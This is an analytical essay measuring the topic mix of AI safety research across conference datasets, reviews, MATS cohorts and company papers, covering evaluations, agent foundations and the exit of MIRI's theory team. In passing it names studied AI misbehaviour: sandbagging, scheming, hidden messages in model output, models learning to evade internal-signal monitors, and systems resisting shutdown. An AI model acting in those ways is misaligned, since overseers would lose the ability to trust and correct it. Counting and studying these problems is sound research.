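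Research that relies so heavily on automated metrics depends on the quality of its benchmarks, the sets of test questions and code that researchers share. Chu and colleagues examined 31 benchmarks for jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination, and found that only 39% had code that ran without changes. When each team makes its own repairs, two papers that use the same benchmark may measure slightly different things. Benchmarks with working code had more citations, but higher scores for code quality made no clear difference to citation counts.

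Silva and Oduro criticise safety research as "a narrow, model-centered agenda". They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who holds that modern Western thought treats the white bourgeois man as if he stood for all humanity. They argue that the prevailing definition of AI safety works similarly, because it determines whose harm counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as bias.

In their data, 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Among safety topics, the share ranges from 2% for interpretability to 22% for red-teaming, with alignment training at 17%. Researchers who document harm to Black communities often use kinds of evidence that are rare in safety papers. Of the 77 papers that name Black communities, 21% use evidence from participants, 19% from deployed systems and 14% from audits.

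The definitions may produce much of this contrast. The rules place most work on social bias in language models in the ethics class, so the safety class excludes many of the papers most likely to study affected people. If the two classes were merged, about 7% of the papers would include studies of people.

Silva and Oduro accept that the classification of race research as ethics is "partly true by construction" and say that their argument does not rest on it. They offer three measures that they consider independent of the class labels:

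- Engagement with race: eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities.
- Vocabulary: only three of the 254 papers that focus on race describe racial harm in safety terms.
- Venue: 55% of those 254 papers appeared at three ethics conferences, which published 2.5% of the corpus.

The first measure depends on the labels, because the rules have already moved most work on bias out of the safety class. The third is more independent but unsurprising, since these conferences specialise in such research. The second is the strongest. It includes papers showing that toxicity filters and alignment training can disadvantage speakers of African American English. These papers still describe the problem as one of ethics, even though measures meant to make models safer cause the harm.

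All three measures concern race, so they do not show whether safety research uses too little evidence from people in general. The definitions explain less of the shortage of audits and studies of deployed systems, because the rules allow studies of how well a chatbot's safeguards work in everyday use. The choice of venues may explain some of it, since the corpus excludes company reports on deployed models and conferences on human–computer interaction, where researchers often study how people use technology.

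## Why do evaluations look small in some counts and large in others?

Evaluations are a small share of the conference data. Silva and Oduro found 11 papers on dangerous-capability evaluations among 2,182 safety papers (0.5%), and the conference tracker has 55 among 2,328 (2.4%). In the 2025 review by Arb Research, evaluations have their own main heading, with 183 listings under twelve agendas. That is 22% of the 826 listings across all the review's sections. Only black-box safety (222) and interpretability (202) have more.

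### One kind of test against a whole heading

Part of the gap arises because these figures describe different things. Dangerous-capability evaluations are one kind of test, while the review's heading covers several.

| Kind of work | Agendas in the 2025 review | Listings |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Autonomy (13), weapons of mass destruction (6), self-replication (3) | 22 |
| Deception and awareness | Deception (13), situational awareness (11), sandbagging, or hiding abilities during a test (9), scheming (7), hidden messages in a model's output (5) | 45 |
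| General and other tests | Capability evaluations (34), other evaluations (20), progress towards human-level AI (5) | 59 |
| Red-teaming | Various red-teams (57) | 57 |

The first group matches the conference category most closely. Its 22 listings are 2.7% of the review, about the same as the tracker's 2.4%. Nearly a third of the listings under the heading are about red-teaming, which is a separate topic in both conference datasets.

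The next table widens the definition of evaluations one step at a time to show how much each kind of work adds to the count. Each row includes the rows above it.

| What counts as an evaluation | Silva and Oduro | Conference tracker | Arb Research, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 11 (0.5%) | 55 (2.4%) | 22 (2.7%) |
| Plus scheming, deception and awareness | 25 (1.1%) | 89 (3.8%) | 67 (8.1%) |
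| Plus harm benchmarks, auditing and general tests | 129 (5.9%) | No such categories | 126 (15.3%) |
| Plus red-teaming | 551 (25.3%) | 375 (16.1%) | 183 (22.2%) |

For Silva and Oduro, the third row adds 91 papers on harm and trustworthiness evaluations and 13 on auditing. The tracker has neither category, so its classifier must have put any safety papers of these kinds under other headings. Some may have gone under dangerous-capability evaluations, which may be one reason the tracker's figure of 55 is so much higher than 11.

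If red-teaming is included, evaluations make up between 16% and 25% of each of the three collections, and most of the disagreement disappears. The mix of evaluation work still differs, since red-teaming accounts for about three-quarters of it in both conference datasets but less than a third in the review.

There is a reasonable case for counting red-teaming as evaluation. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 test for known risks using prepared material, such as a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 look for new examples of known risks, sometimes by generating attacks automatically. A paper that releases a set of attacks and reports how often they succeed against each model is both red-teaming and evaluation. But many red-teaming papers propose a stronger attack and test models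 mainly to show that it works, so the 25% is better read as an upper limit for Silva and Oduro's data than as an estimate.

The review also covers a single year, while the conference datasets go back to 2019 or 2020, when hardly anyone was writing evaluations of language models. This difference in period can explain only some of the gap. Even if all 129 of Silva and Oduro's evaluation papers outside red-teaming dated from 2025, they would make up 10% of that year's 1,282 safety papers, compared with 15% in the review. On the same assumption, the 11 dangerous-capability papers would make up less than 1%.

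### The missing benchmark tracks

NeurIPS has a separate track for datasets and benchmarks, and Silva and Oduro left such tracks out. The tracker seems to omit it too. Its 2023 total for its three conferences is 6,619 papers, which exactly matches the number of main-track papers Silva and Oduro collected from the same conferences.

The omission matters because the track exists partly to publish evaluations. NeurIPS says the organisers set it up in 2021 for work on datasets, benchmarks and evaluation methods that often did not fit among ordinary research papers. In 2025, 84% of the accepted papers introduced new datasets as part of a benchmark or evaluation. The organisers also describe an increased focus on evaluating large language models, but they do not say how many papers concern safety.

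A rough calculation shows how much the track could change the result. NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) reports 987 submissions for 2023, 1,820 for 2024 and 1,995 for 2025, a total of 4,802. If the track accepted a quarter of them, in line with the usual 20% to 30% at the tracker's three conferences, that would be about 1,200 papers. The table adds different proportions of these papers to Silva and Oduro's data, leaving out red-teaming.

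| Safety evaluations as a share of the track | Papers added | Evaluation share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 129 of 2,182 (5.9%) |
| 5% | 60 | 189 of 2,242 (8.4%) |
| 10% | 120 | 249 of 2,302 (10.8%) |
| 20% | 240 | 369 of 2,422 (15.2%) |

About one paper in five in the missing track would have to be a safety evaluation for the share to reach the review's 15%. That seems high, because the track also covers AI for science and many specialised applications, and safety papers made up 6.4% of the ten conferences' main-track papers in 2025. The missing track could plausibly account for a few percentage points of the difference, but probably not all of it.

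### Tests that do not mention safety

An evaluation can also appear in the main track and still not count as safety research. Silva and Oduro's class for general machine learning includes papers on datasets and resources that have no safety focus, and their classifier uses only the title and abstract. Their rules allow benchmarks of harmful behaviour in advanced models to count as safety research, so the papers most likely to be left out are tests of models' abilities.

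Suppose a paper measures how long a software task an AI agent can finish unaided. The result matters to people worried about loss of control, because an agent needs this kind of ability to act on its own for long. If the abstract describes the test only as a measure of progress, the classifier is unlikely to label the paper as safety research, but a person compiling a review by hand can still include it.

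Arb Research's compilers try to leave out general capability tests, but their review has 52 listings under the agendas on capabilities, autonomy and progress towards human-level AI. If a classifier had dropped all 52 because their abstracts didn't mention safety, evaluations other than red-teaming would fall from 15.3% of the review to 9.6% (74 of 774). That is an extreme assumption, but it would bring the share down to about the maximum consistent with Silva and Oduro's data for 2025.

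### Evaluations published elsewhere

Evaluators often publish on their own websites, so counts of conference papers can miss their work. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do autonomously, lists 15 of its reports on particular models in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It published 13 of them by the end of 2025, more than the 11 dangerous-capability papers that Silva and Oduro found at ten conferences over six years.

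Researchers usually get a conference paper accepted by inventing a new test, whereas the evaluators who write these reports may run much the same tests on each new model. Conference counts therefore mostly reflect the development of evaluations and are a poor measure of how often anyone uses them.

Governments also do a lot of testing that produces few papers. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested more than 30 advanced models. The institute published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary of two years of results, on its own site. A conference dataset would also miss its study of AI persuasion, with over 76,000 participants, which appeared in the journal *Science*. But some of the institute's research does reach conferences. *UKAISI at NeurIPS 2025* (UK AISI, 2025) announced ten papers at that conference, on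 subjects ranging from safeguards against misuse to loss of control.

AI companies put many of their test results in system cards, which no count of papers includes. Even *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), a study designed to capture company research, left them out. It covers 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. Its main database, OpenAlex, omits papers that companies publish only on their own websites and had none from Anthropic, so Strauss and colleagues gathered Anthropic's and OpenAI's research from the companies' sites.

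Strauss and colleagues made testing and evaluation one of their eight categories. They found that the companies' research increasingly concentrated on that category and on model alignment, while attention to bias declined. Their definition of safety is broad, but the result suggests that evaluations look more important when a dataset includes company websites and gives evaluations their own category.

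Counts that exclude preprints may also miss some evaluation work. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks released since 2018 and reports that 36% exist only as arXiv preprints. It lists 46 such preprints, which is 24% of 195, so the 36% probably refers only to benchmarks with a known publication venue. One of the 46 preprints is AdvBench, a set of harmful requests with more than 2,600 citations.

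*Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of 262 papers on testing AI agents, has a similar proportion of preprints. Preprints make up 42% of the collection and 28 of the 61 papers mainly about safety. Leaving them out lowers the number of evaluation papers, but it lowers evaluations' share of safety research only if other safety papers reach conferences more often than evaluation papers do. Neither catalogue includes the papers on other topics needed to check this.

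### Has evaluation grown since 2023?

Dangerous-capability evaluations have gained share at the main conferences but remain a small topic. The tracker's builders say the topic appeared "essentially from zero" after the early years. If nearly all of the topic's 55 papers date from 2023 or later, they make up about 2.5% of the 2,214 safety papers since then.

For evaluations in general, the available yearly figures measure different things and do not all point the same way.

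| Year | New safety benchmarks (Solanke) | Papers on testing AI agents (*Beyond Component Testing*) | Submissions to the NeurIPS benchmark track | METR reports on models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 14 | See 2023 | – | – |
| 2023 | 57 | 27 from 2019 to 2023 | 987 | 1 |
| 2024 | About 47 | 26 | 1,820 | 3 |
| 2025 | Under 40 | 151 | 1,995 | 9 |
| 2026 | Incomplete | 58 from January to March | – | 2 so far |

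Solanke gives the number of benchmarks for 2023 and the percentage changes before and after that year. The other figures in that column can be calculated from these. The number of benchmarks quadrupled in 2023, fell by 18% in 2024 and fell more steeply in 2025. Solanke interprets this as a shift from creating benchmarks to refining and maintaining them.

There is some reason to doubt that maintenance has taken over, since the catalogue lists 137 of its 195 benchmarks as having stale code repositories. The decline could also come from how the catalogue was compiled, because recent benchmarks have had less time to become known and are easier to miss. Yu and colleagues collected 210 benchmarks, but they stopped adding more once new ones revealed no new patterns, so the size of their sample does not measure the size of the field and cannot settle the matter.

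Researchers may also have moved from testing chatbots to testing agents, which can use tools and act over many steps. *Beyond Component Testing* includes nearly six times as many papers from 2025 as from 2024, and the rate was higher still in the first three months of 2026. But only 61 of its 262 papers are mainly about safety, and the review does not give yearly figures for those. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers only safety and security, and identifies 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. These 40 benchmarks show that a new line of evaluation research has formed, but they are too few to show whether benchmarks as a whole became more common.

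Submissions to the NeurIPS track doubled between 2023 and 2025, while safety papers at Silva and Oduro's ten conferences increased eightfold. The track's growth alone is therefore no reason to think that evaluations gained share within safety research, though safety benchmarks may have grown faster than the rest of the track.

More people are publishing evaluations than in 2023, and they are testing a wider range of behaviour. No dataset combines conference papers, benchmark tracks and evaluators' reports for each year, so it is unknown whether evaluations as a whole make up a larger share of safety research.

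Even a single evaluator's reports are hard to compare over time, because counting only those on individual models would miss its other work. METR's reports on individual models rose from one in 2023 to nine in 2025, then fell to two in 2026. In 2026, METR also carried out two longer risk assessment exercises, from February to March and from August to October, and it now reviews developers' own risk assessments. Its proposals for future assessments cover whether a company's internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught, and how much automation is speeding up the company's research.

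## Has conceptual and theoretical work shrunk, or has the rest outgrown it?

Silva and Oduro report the steepest decline for agent foundations, which fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. They write that the topic "almost disappeared", although the number of papers on it hardly changed.

| Period | All safety papers | Agent foundations | Share of safety papers | Per 10,000 accepted papers |
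|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | 6 | 17.6% | 8.6 |
| 2021–2024 | 866 | 23 (about 6 a year) | 2.7% | 5.5 |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 8 | 0.6% | 4.0 |

The counts for 2020 and 2025 are calculated from the published percentages, and the middle row is the remainder of the 37 agent foundations papers. Agent foundations would have needed 226 papers in 2025 to keep its 2020 share as other topics grew.

Agent foundations' share of safety papers fell 28-fold, but it would have fallen 13-fold even if the topic had grown as fast as the conferences, because safety's share of all accepted papers rose 13-fold. The conferences nearly tripled in size while the number of agent foundations papers rose by a third, which accounts for the remaining factor of about 2.2. This slower growth could be due to chance. If the topic had grown exactly as fast as the conferences, there would still have been about a one-in-eight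 chance that at least six of the 14 papers from 2020 and 2025 would be from 2020.

Six papers are also too few to estimate the 2020 share precisely. The 95% interval is about 8% to 34% for 2020 and 0.3% to 1.2% for 2025. The intervals don't overlap, so the share almost certainly fell, but the fall could have been as small as sevenfold. These intervals don't account for labelling errors. If the classifier had put two of the six papers under other safety topics, the 2020 share would have been 12%.

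The conference tracker has 27 papers on agent foundations from 2019 to 2026, or 1.2% of its safety papers. That is an average of between three and four a year, too few to show a trend.

### Theory under other labels

Agent foundations is only part of conceptual and theoretical work. A proof about how a weak judge could supervise a stronger system is also theoretical, but it would probably count as scalable oversight. One of the 2020 papers in Silva and Oduro's safety class used Indigenous theories of knowledge to argue about controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. That paper is also conceptual, but it has little in common with the mathematics of idealised agents.

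Silva and Oduro's coding scheme has separate labels for formal theory, conceptual or legal analysis, formal proof, and papers that rest on argument alone. They have not published the shares for these labels, but their other figures give a rough upper limit. Since 93.8% of the 2,182 safety papers use automated metrics, at most about 135 could be purely conceptual or theoretical. Some of these must study people or use other evidence, so the share over the six years was probably below 6%.

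The genealogy of AI safety shows a similar apparent collapse. Its "foundations and strategy" family, which covers agent foundations, value learning, forecasting and broad reasoning about global risks, fell from 67% of recorded events in 2005–2013 (six of nine) to 6% in 2024–2026 (about five of 82), excluding grants. The family's yearly rate was higher in the second period, which is much shorter, though the records for recent years are also fuller.

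Some of the recent events in the table are organisations closing or leaving a subject. The last event listed for agent foundations is an organisation dropping the subject in 2024, and the 2024 entries also include the closure of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, an early centre for work on global risks. The table seems to omit the founding of two small agent foundations groups in 2022 and 2023.

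### Where theorists publish

Theory is much more prominent in Arb Research's 2025 review, which includes blog posts. Its theory heading has nine agendas with 65 listings.

| Agenda | What the researchers are trying to do | Listings |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Define ideas such as agency, optimisation and decision-making precisely | 10 |
| Behaviour alignment theory | Predict from formal models whether powerful systems would, for example, seek power | 10 |
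| Natural abstractions | Explain how systems learn concepts and when two systems share them | 10 |
| Other corrigibility | Find out what stops a system from reliably accepting correction | 9 |
| High-actuation spaces | Infer a system's goals whatever kind of hardware it runs on | 7 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Build a mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and AI | 6 |
| Heuristic explanations | Formalise explanations of a network well enough to predict rare, extreme behaviour | 5 |
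| Tiling agents | Work out how a system that modifies itself could lose its alignment | 4 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | Prove that a safety method works if it has enough data, training and capacity | 4 |

The 65 listings make up 7.9% of the review's total. The agenda named "agent foundations" accounts for only 1.2%, the same share as in the conference tracker, but most of the other agendas would also fit Silva and Oduro's category, whose full name is "Agent Foundations & Alignment Theory". On that reading, theory made up about 8% of the review in 2025 and 0.6% of conference safety papers. Adding the review's agendas on theory for multiple AI systems (12 listings) and on systems that are safe by construction (13) would raise theory's share of the review to 10.9%.

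The review lists more theory for one year than the ten conferences published in six years, although a listing can be a short post or a repeat.

This gap between the review and the conferences also appears in experimental work. AI control, the study of how to get useful work from a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm, is mostly experimental. The review has 22 listings for it in 2025, while Silva and Oduro found two papers in six years and the tracker found nine in eight years. Together, control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risk account for 28 of the 2,182 papers in Silva and Oduro's dataset. Subjects that developed within the safety community seem to reach conferences slowly or not at all, whether or not they involve experiments.

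The best place to look for theory would be the Alignment Forum and LessWrong. When Kirchner and colleagues grouped texts from up to 2022, close to a third fell in the cluster on foundations, and most of that cluster came from the forum. Nobody seems to have repeated the exercise for later years, and the tracker's builders mention forum posts only as possible future work. The most useful figure here, the change in theory's share of forum writing since 2023, therefore seems not to exist.

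Preprint counts are a poor substitute because the phrase "agent foundations" is recent on arXiv and arXiv's rules on position papers may exclude some conceptual writing. In the genealogy, the ratio of grants to arXiv papers is higher for agent foundations than for the rest of the field. This could be because theorists publish elsewhere or because they publish little.

### The loss of the main theory group

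The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that established agent foundations as a research programme, no longer has a team working on it. MIRI (2024) explains that alignment research, its own and the wider field's, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". MIRI now tries to persuade policymakers and the public to halt development of the most advanced AI. Lack of money doesn't explain the decision, since MIRI expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years.

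MIRI's agent foundations team left the institute at the end of June 2024. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team there, had become pessimistic about getting significant results in time. According to MIRI, its leaders had considered giving the team a different focus or hosting it as an independent group with separate funding. Instead, the members left to continue as independent researchers. One of them, Abram Demski, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that the decision process had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, followed by grant and job applications. More than a month after losing his job, he had no funding and was asking readers to support him through Patreon.

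The timing suggests that this departure did not cause the conference trend. Agent foundations averaged 2.7% of safety papers over 2021–2024, so most of the fall in share had happened before the team left. In 2025, the first full year after the departure, there were eight agent foundations papers, slightly more than the earlier yearly average. MIRI had also shifted its main focus from agent foundations to more engineering-heavy research in 2017, and it began to cut back its alignment research in late 2020.

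The departure matters more for the number of people doing theory. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates how many people work at technical AI safety organisations.

| Category | Organisations active in 2025 | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Dovetail (5), CORAL (2), Orthogonal (1) | 8 |
| Other theory | Alignment Research Center | 4 |
| Evaluations | UK AI Security Institute, METR, Apollo Research | 100 |
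| Interpretability | Ten organisations, including Anthropic (40) | 122 |
| All technical safety | 67 organisations | 604 |

The eight people in agent foundations are 1.3% of the total. The dataset lists ten former MIRI research staff, so MIRI's exit removed more than half of the people at organisations devoted to the subject. None of the 20 technical organisations founded in 2024 and 2025 is in the agent foundations category.

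These numbers are rough because the author found organisations through Google searches and an AI research tool, then estimated staff from their websites. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI replied that its true figure was about 18, not ten, and that the list missed many academics. It also omits most independent researchers, probably including the people who had just left MIRI. The estimate assigns each organisation to one category, so a theorist at Google DeepMind would not be counted under theory.

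New activity includes a fellowship in agent foundations, run by Dovetail, and ILIAD, a conference for theorists. In *Open Thread Winter 2025/26*, a Dovetail fellow who joined in November 2025 describes trying to extend results on which agents must contain a model of the world. The largest sum has gone to a different kind of theory, provably safe AI. The genealogy records a £59 million budget for Safeguarded AI, a programme at the British research agency ARIA that the staff estimate puts in that category. Some mathematical approaches to safety have therefore found large funders, even though agent foundations has remained tiny.

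### Did researchers avoid the hard problems?

Wentworth (2024) argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* that most safety researchers choose problems because they can make visible progress on them, and leave aside the problems that would determine whether people survive the arrival of much more capable AI.

Much of the argument is about selection. Wentworth imagines two newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, sees that she is making no progress, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides for a judge, and soon has small results. He keeps going and keeps his funding, although his results may not bear on the hard problem. If this happens often enough, most of the field ends up doing work like Bob's.

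Wentworth adds that individuals turn away from a hard problem as soon as they see no way to start, and that AI companies prefer theories of safety that let them keep building. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, who would see more ways to start. Soares had already argued that research proposals at the time neglected a central difficulty, which is that a system's abilities might suddenly extend to many new areas while its alignment did not.

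The opposing view is that experiments became the better way to learn. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* points out that almost all progress in deep learning has been empirical, "often via dumb hacks and intuitions", and predicts the same for alignment. In the discussion of *The Field of AI Alignment*, one critic added that theorists lack reliable feedback. A theorist can produce elegant mathematics for years without finding out whether it applies to any system anyone will build, whereas an experiment on a language model can fail within a day.

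Another critic argued that work can appear to avoid the central problem and still be progress on it, and compared the dispute with an earlier one about language. Some researchers had dismissed neural networks for not addressing the true nature of meaning, and simply making models larger looked unambitious, but the larger models turned out to be much more capable.

Wentworth accepted part of this but proposed judging research by whether it would still be useful once the rest of the problem had been solved and AI systems had changed in ways nobody can yet predict. A method that stops a present-day chatbot from giving harmful answers might fail that test. Both sides agree that researchers favour tractable problems, so I think the main disagreement is about whether results on those problems will carry over to more capable systems.

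The share of theory is a poor measure of what Wentworth objects to. Wentworth does not claim that only theorists make progress on hard problems, and in the discussion exempts much of interpretability, saying that the field might plausibly handle the core problems if it had about ten times as long. Interpretability is the largest topic in both conference datasets, so there may be a good deal of work that Wentworth values even though agent foundations has a small share.

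*Orthodox Problems* (2025), from Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, provides a more direct measure. It lists 13 problems that one school of thought considers central, with the compilers' guesses about which of them each agenda would help with if it succeeded.

| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligent system could fool its human supervisors | 26 |
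| Human values are hard to specify, and small errors matter | 24 |
| A system has reasons to resist shutdown or correction | 6 |
| The plans needed to prevent a catastrophe may be too complex for people to check | 0 |

Wentworth's complaint is that agendas can aim at hard problems but study only easy versions of them, so it is not refuted by the many agendas that aim at problems theorists also consider central. The counts also give a two-person project the same weight as a programme with hundreds of staff.

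Paper counts rule out the possibility that theorists abandoned conference publishing after 2020. They cannot separate the two main explanations, because both predict a flat number of theory papers alongside rapid growth in experiments. They also miss researchers who may spend months on a hard problem and publish nothing. A classifier may well file a paper under interpretability if it tests a theoretical idea on a language model, as researchers have begun to do with natural abstractions.

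MIRI's researchers were theory's best-known advocates, and their retreat may itself have led others to leave the subject or never start. A commenter whose work the institute had supported said that many people took its declaration of defeat to mean that any similar approach was doomed. Interviews with people who considered theoretical work and chose another subject could test whether this happened. To test Wentworth's criterion, researchers could check which safety methods published several years ago still work on today's models.

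## Did newcomers change the mix, or did established groups move as well?

Agent foundations' share of papers fell, although its output barely changed, because so many papers on other subjects appeared. Most of those papers had no link to the organisations or funders usually associated with AI safety. In the conference tracker, five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had such a link, compared with 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text the tracker's builders could retrieve. The number of papers with a link rose 30-fold, while the number without one rose from 4 to 804 and made up 85% of the increase.

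Nine papers are a weak baseline, but the totals also show a decline. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers have a link, including about 445 from 2020 to 2025, a third of that period's papers. The builders describe the decline as slight, but on these figures the share roughly halved in 2026. That year's count does not yet include NeurIPS.

To find the links, the builders searched each paper's first page and acknowledgments for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then classified each match as an affiliation, an acknowledgment or only a mention. The result is a lower bound, because the search misses organisations that aren't on the list and credits deep in an appendix. The builders estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations. Correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17%.

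The choice between counting lead organisations and counting all affiliations matters more. Google DeepMind led 42 of the papers but had an author on 107. Part of this gap comes from how companies take part in research. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which covers papers from two leading conferences, found that joint papers mostly had academic first authors, so counts by lead organisation understate the companies' part. Established funders also support work at other organisations, and Open Philanthropy alone appears in the acknowledgments of 120 safety papers.

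### Outsiders are not always newcomers

The tracker's figures show where papers came from, not how long their authors had worked on the subject. Someone in the first month of a safety fellowship counts as part of the safety organisations, while a university group that has studied adversarial examples for a decade does not.

Roytburg and Miller's safety and ethics dataset gives a rough idea of how many authors specialise. Only 22% of its 20,690 authors had two or more papers in it. The figure was 13% among those who wrote only on safety, but this understates the share for safety researchers in general because prolific authors often end up in the mixed category. Many of the one-time authors may have long careers in other parts of machine learning. Others may have published their first safety paper in 2024 or 2025 and had little time to write a second.

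The geography of the field has also changed. The table gives ETO's figures for 2019–2024, under its broad definition of safety.

| Country | Safety articles | Growth in yearly output | Share of all safety articles | Share of highly cited ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 21% | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 12% | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 5% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 4% | 6% |
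| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 4% | 2% |

China's yearly output nearly tripled relative to US output, and India's rose more than ninefold from a small base. In ETO's earlier release, Tsinghua University ranked fifth and was the only institution outside the United States in the top ten. It now ranks second and the Chinese Academy of Sciences third, although ETO's revisions to its affiliation records may explain part of the change. ETO doesn't divide safety articles by topic, so these figures don't show whether the new authors work on different topics.

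### Separating the two mechanisms

A topic's share of the field can change in two ways. Groups of researchers can change what they work on, or groups with different interests can grow at different rates. Economists and demographers separate such effects with a shift-share decomposition. Each group has a weight, which is its share of all safety papers, and a topic share, which is the proportion of its own papers on the topic. Then:

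Change in overall topic share = Σ (average weight × change in topic share) + Σ (average topic share × change in weight)

The sums run over all groups, and each average is the mean of the values in the first and last years. The first sum measures change within groups, and the second measures the effect of some groups growing faster than others. Using averages makes the two sums add up exactly to the total change.

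Here is an example with invented numbers. A field publishes 100 papers in the first year and 1,000 in the last.

| | Established groups | Other groups | Whole field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, first year | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Interpretability papers, first year | 30 (50%) | 10 (25%) | 40 (40%) |
| Papers, last year | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Interpretability papers, last year | 80 (40%) | 200 (25%) | 280 (28%) |

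Interpretability's share falls by 12 percentage points. In the first sum, the established groups have an average weight of 40% and their topic share falls by 10 points, which contributes −4 points. The other groups' topic share doesn't change, so they contribute nothing. In the second sum, the established groups have an average topic share of 45% and their weight falls by 40 points, which contributes −18 points. The other groups have an average topic share of 25% and their weight rises by 40 points, which contributes +10 points. The change in weights therefore accounts for 8 of the 12 points.

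With only two groups, the second sum is the difference between their average topic shares multiplied by the change in weight (20% × −40 points = −8 points). An influx of outsiders can't change the mix this way if they work on the same topics, in the same proportions, as everyone else.

True newcomers need a slightly different formula because they have no papers in the first year, and so no starting topic share. The overall change equals the change among established researchers, plus the newcomers' final weight multiplied by the difference between the two groups' final topic shares (newcomers' minus established researchers').

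Nobody seems to have published either calculation for AI safety papers. The tracker's builders have collected each paper's year, topic and organisational links, which is enough for a first attempt. Silva and Oduro report papers by venue and year, so their data would support a decomposition by conference but not by type of author. The choice of groups matters because change "within" a broad group such as universities can come from new people replacing old ones, even if no individual changed subject.

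### A training programme changes course

The clearest evidence of a deliberate shift comes from MATS, a fellowship in which people entering AI safety do about ten weeks of research under experienced mentors. After its Winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS announced it would move away from "such a large interpretability dominance".

| Cohort | Interpretability | Evaluations | Oversight and control | What the percentages count |
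|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | About 20%, mechanistic only | About 33%, with demonstrations | – | Final projects |
| Winter 2023–24 | 44% | 18%, with demonstrations | 17% | Scholars' research |
| Summer 2024 | 35% | 17%, with demonstrations | 27% | Plan before the cohort |
| Winter 2024–25 | 23% | 22% | 31% | Scholars, by mentor's track |
| Summer 2025 | 17% | 22% | 33% | Posters, without the security track |

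Interpretability's fall since Winter 2023–24 is much larger than differences in counting are likely to produce. But the Summer 2023 figures suggest that its share had risen sharply just beforehand, so a comparison starting that summer would show a much smaller change. Most of the places it lost after the winter went to oversight and control, and evaluations gained only a few points. The last row is based on the project list in MATS (2025) and excludes security because earlier cohorts had no such track.

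A shortage of interpretability mentors did not cause the fall. For Winter 2024–25, MATS accepted 7 of the 24 mentors who applied in interpretability (29%), compared with 11 of 18 in oversight and control (61%) and 8 of 14 in evaluations (57%). Twelve advisers, half of whom worked on some kind of interpretability, rated the applicants. MATS generally accepted those with an average rating of at least 7 out of 10 and chose some with lower ratings to keep a range of subjects. The selection therefore reflects both expert ratings and policy, though MATS later said the cohort had "deliberately rebalanced its research portfolio".

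Researchers abandoned interpretability methods less than the tracks suggest, because some projects in other tracks still used them. One Summer 2025 poster in the evaluations track used probes and activation steering to study how a model represents itself. Another, in the oversight and control track, tested whether models can learn to evade monitors that read their internal signals.

MATS also shows why the influence of newcomers is hard to separate from that of established researchers. Most of its scholars are new to the field, but advisers choose the mentors and mentors choose the scholars. If a scholar's first paper is about control rather than interpretability, a count by author would attribute the change to a newcomer, even though established researchers had set the direction.

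The series is hard to continue because applicants for Summer 2026 chose between broad tracks such as "Empirical" and "Theory", which do not separate interpretability from evaluations (*MATS fellow selection*, 2026).

### What AI companies publish

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) provides a baseline for the leading developers. It assigns one topic to each of 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024 that appeared on the websites of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, or whose first author worked at one of those companies. The table shows the results beside the nearest topics in the conference tracker.

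| Topic | Three companies, 2022 to mid-2024 | Three conferences, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback, including scalable oversight | 39% | 27% |
| Interpretability | 24%, mechanistic only | 28% |
| Robustness and red-teaming | 13% | 25% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11% | 2% |

The companies published relatively more on training with feedback and less on attacks and defences. If the gap is real, rapid growth in university research would by itself have pushed the field towards attacks and defences. But some of the gap in evaluations comes from including company websites.

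Delaney and colleagues pooled two and a half years of data, so their figures can't show a trend. But they predicted little growth in companies' work on "model organisms", models that researchers train to have a flaw such as deceptiveness, because companies had weak incentives to study them. They found one such paper and thought that progress might depend on outside funding. At least four of the MATS posters from Summer 2025 have model organisms in their titles, so a philanthropically funded programme did take up the subject, though this is little evidence of what companies did on their own.

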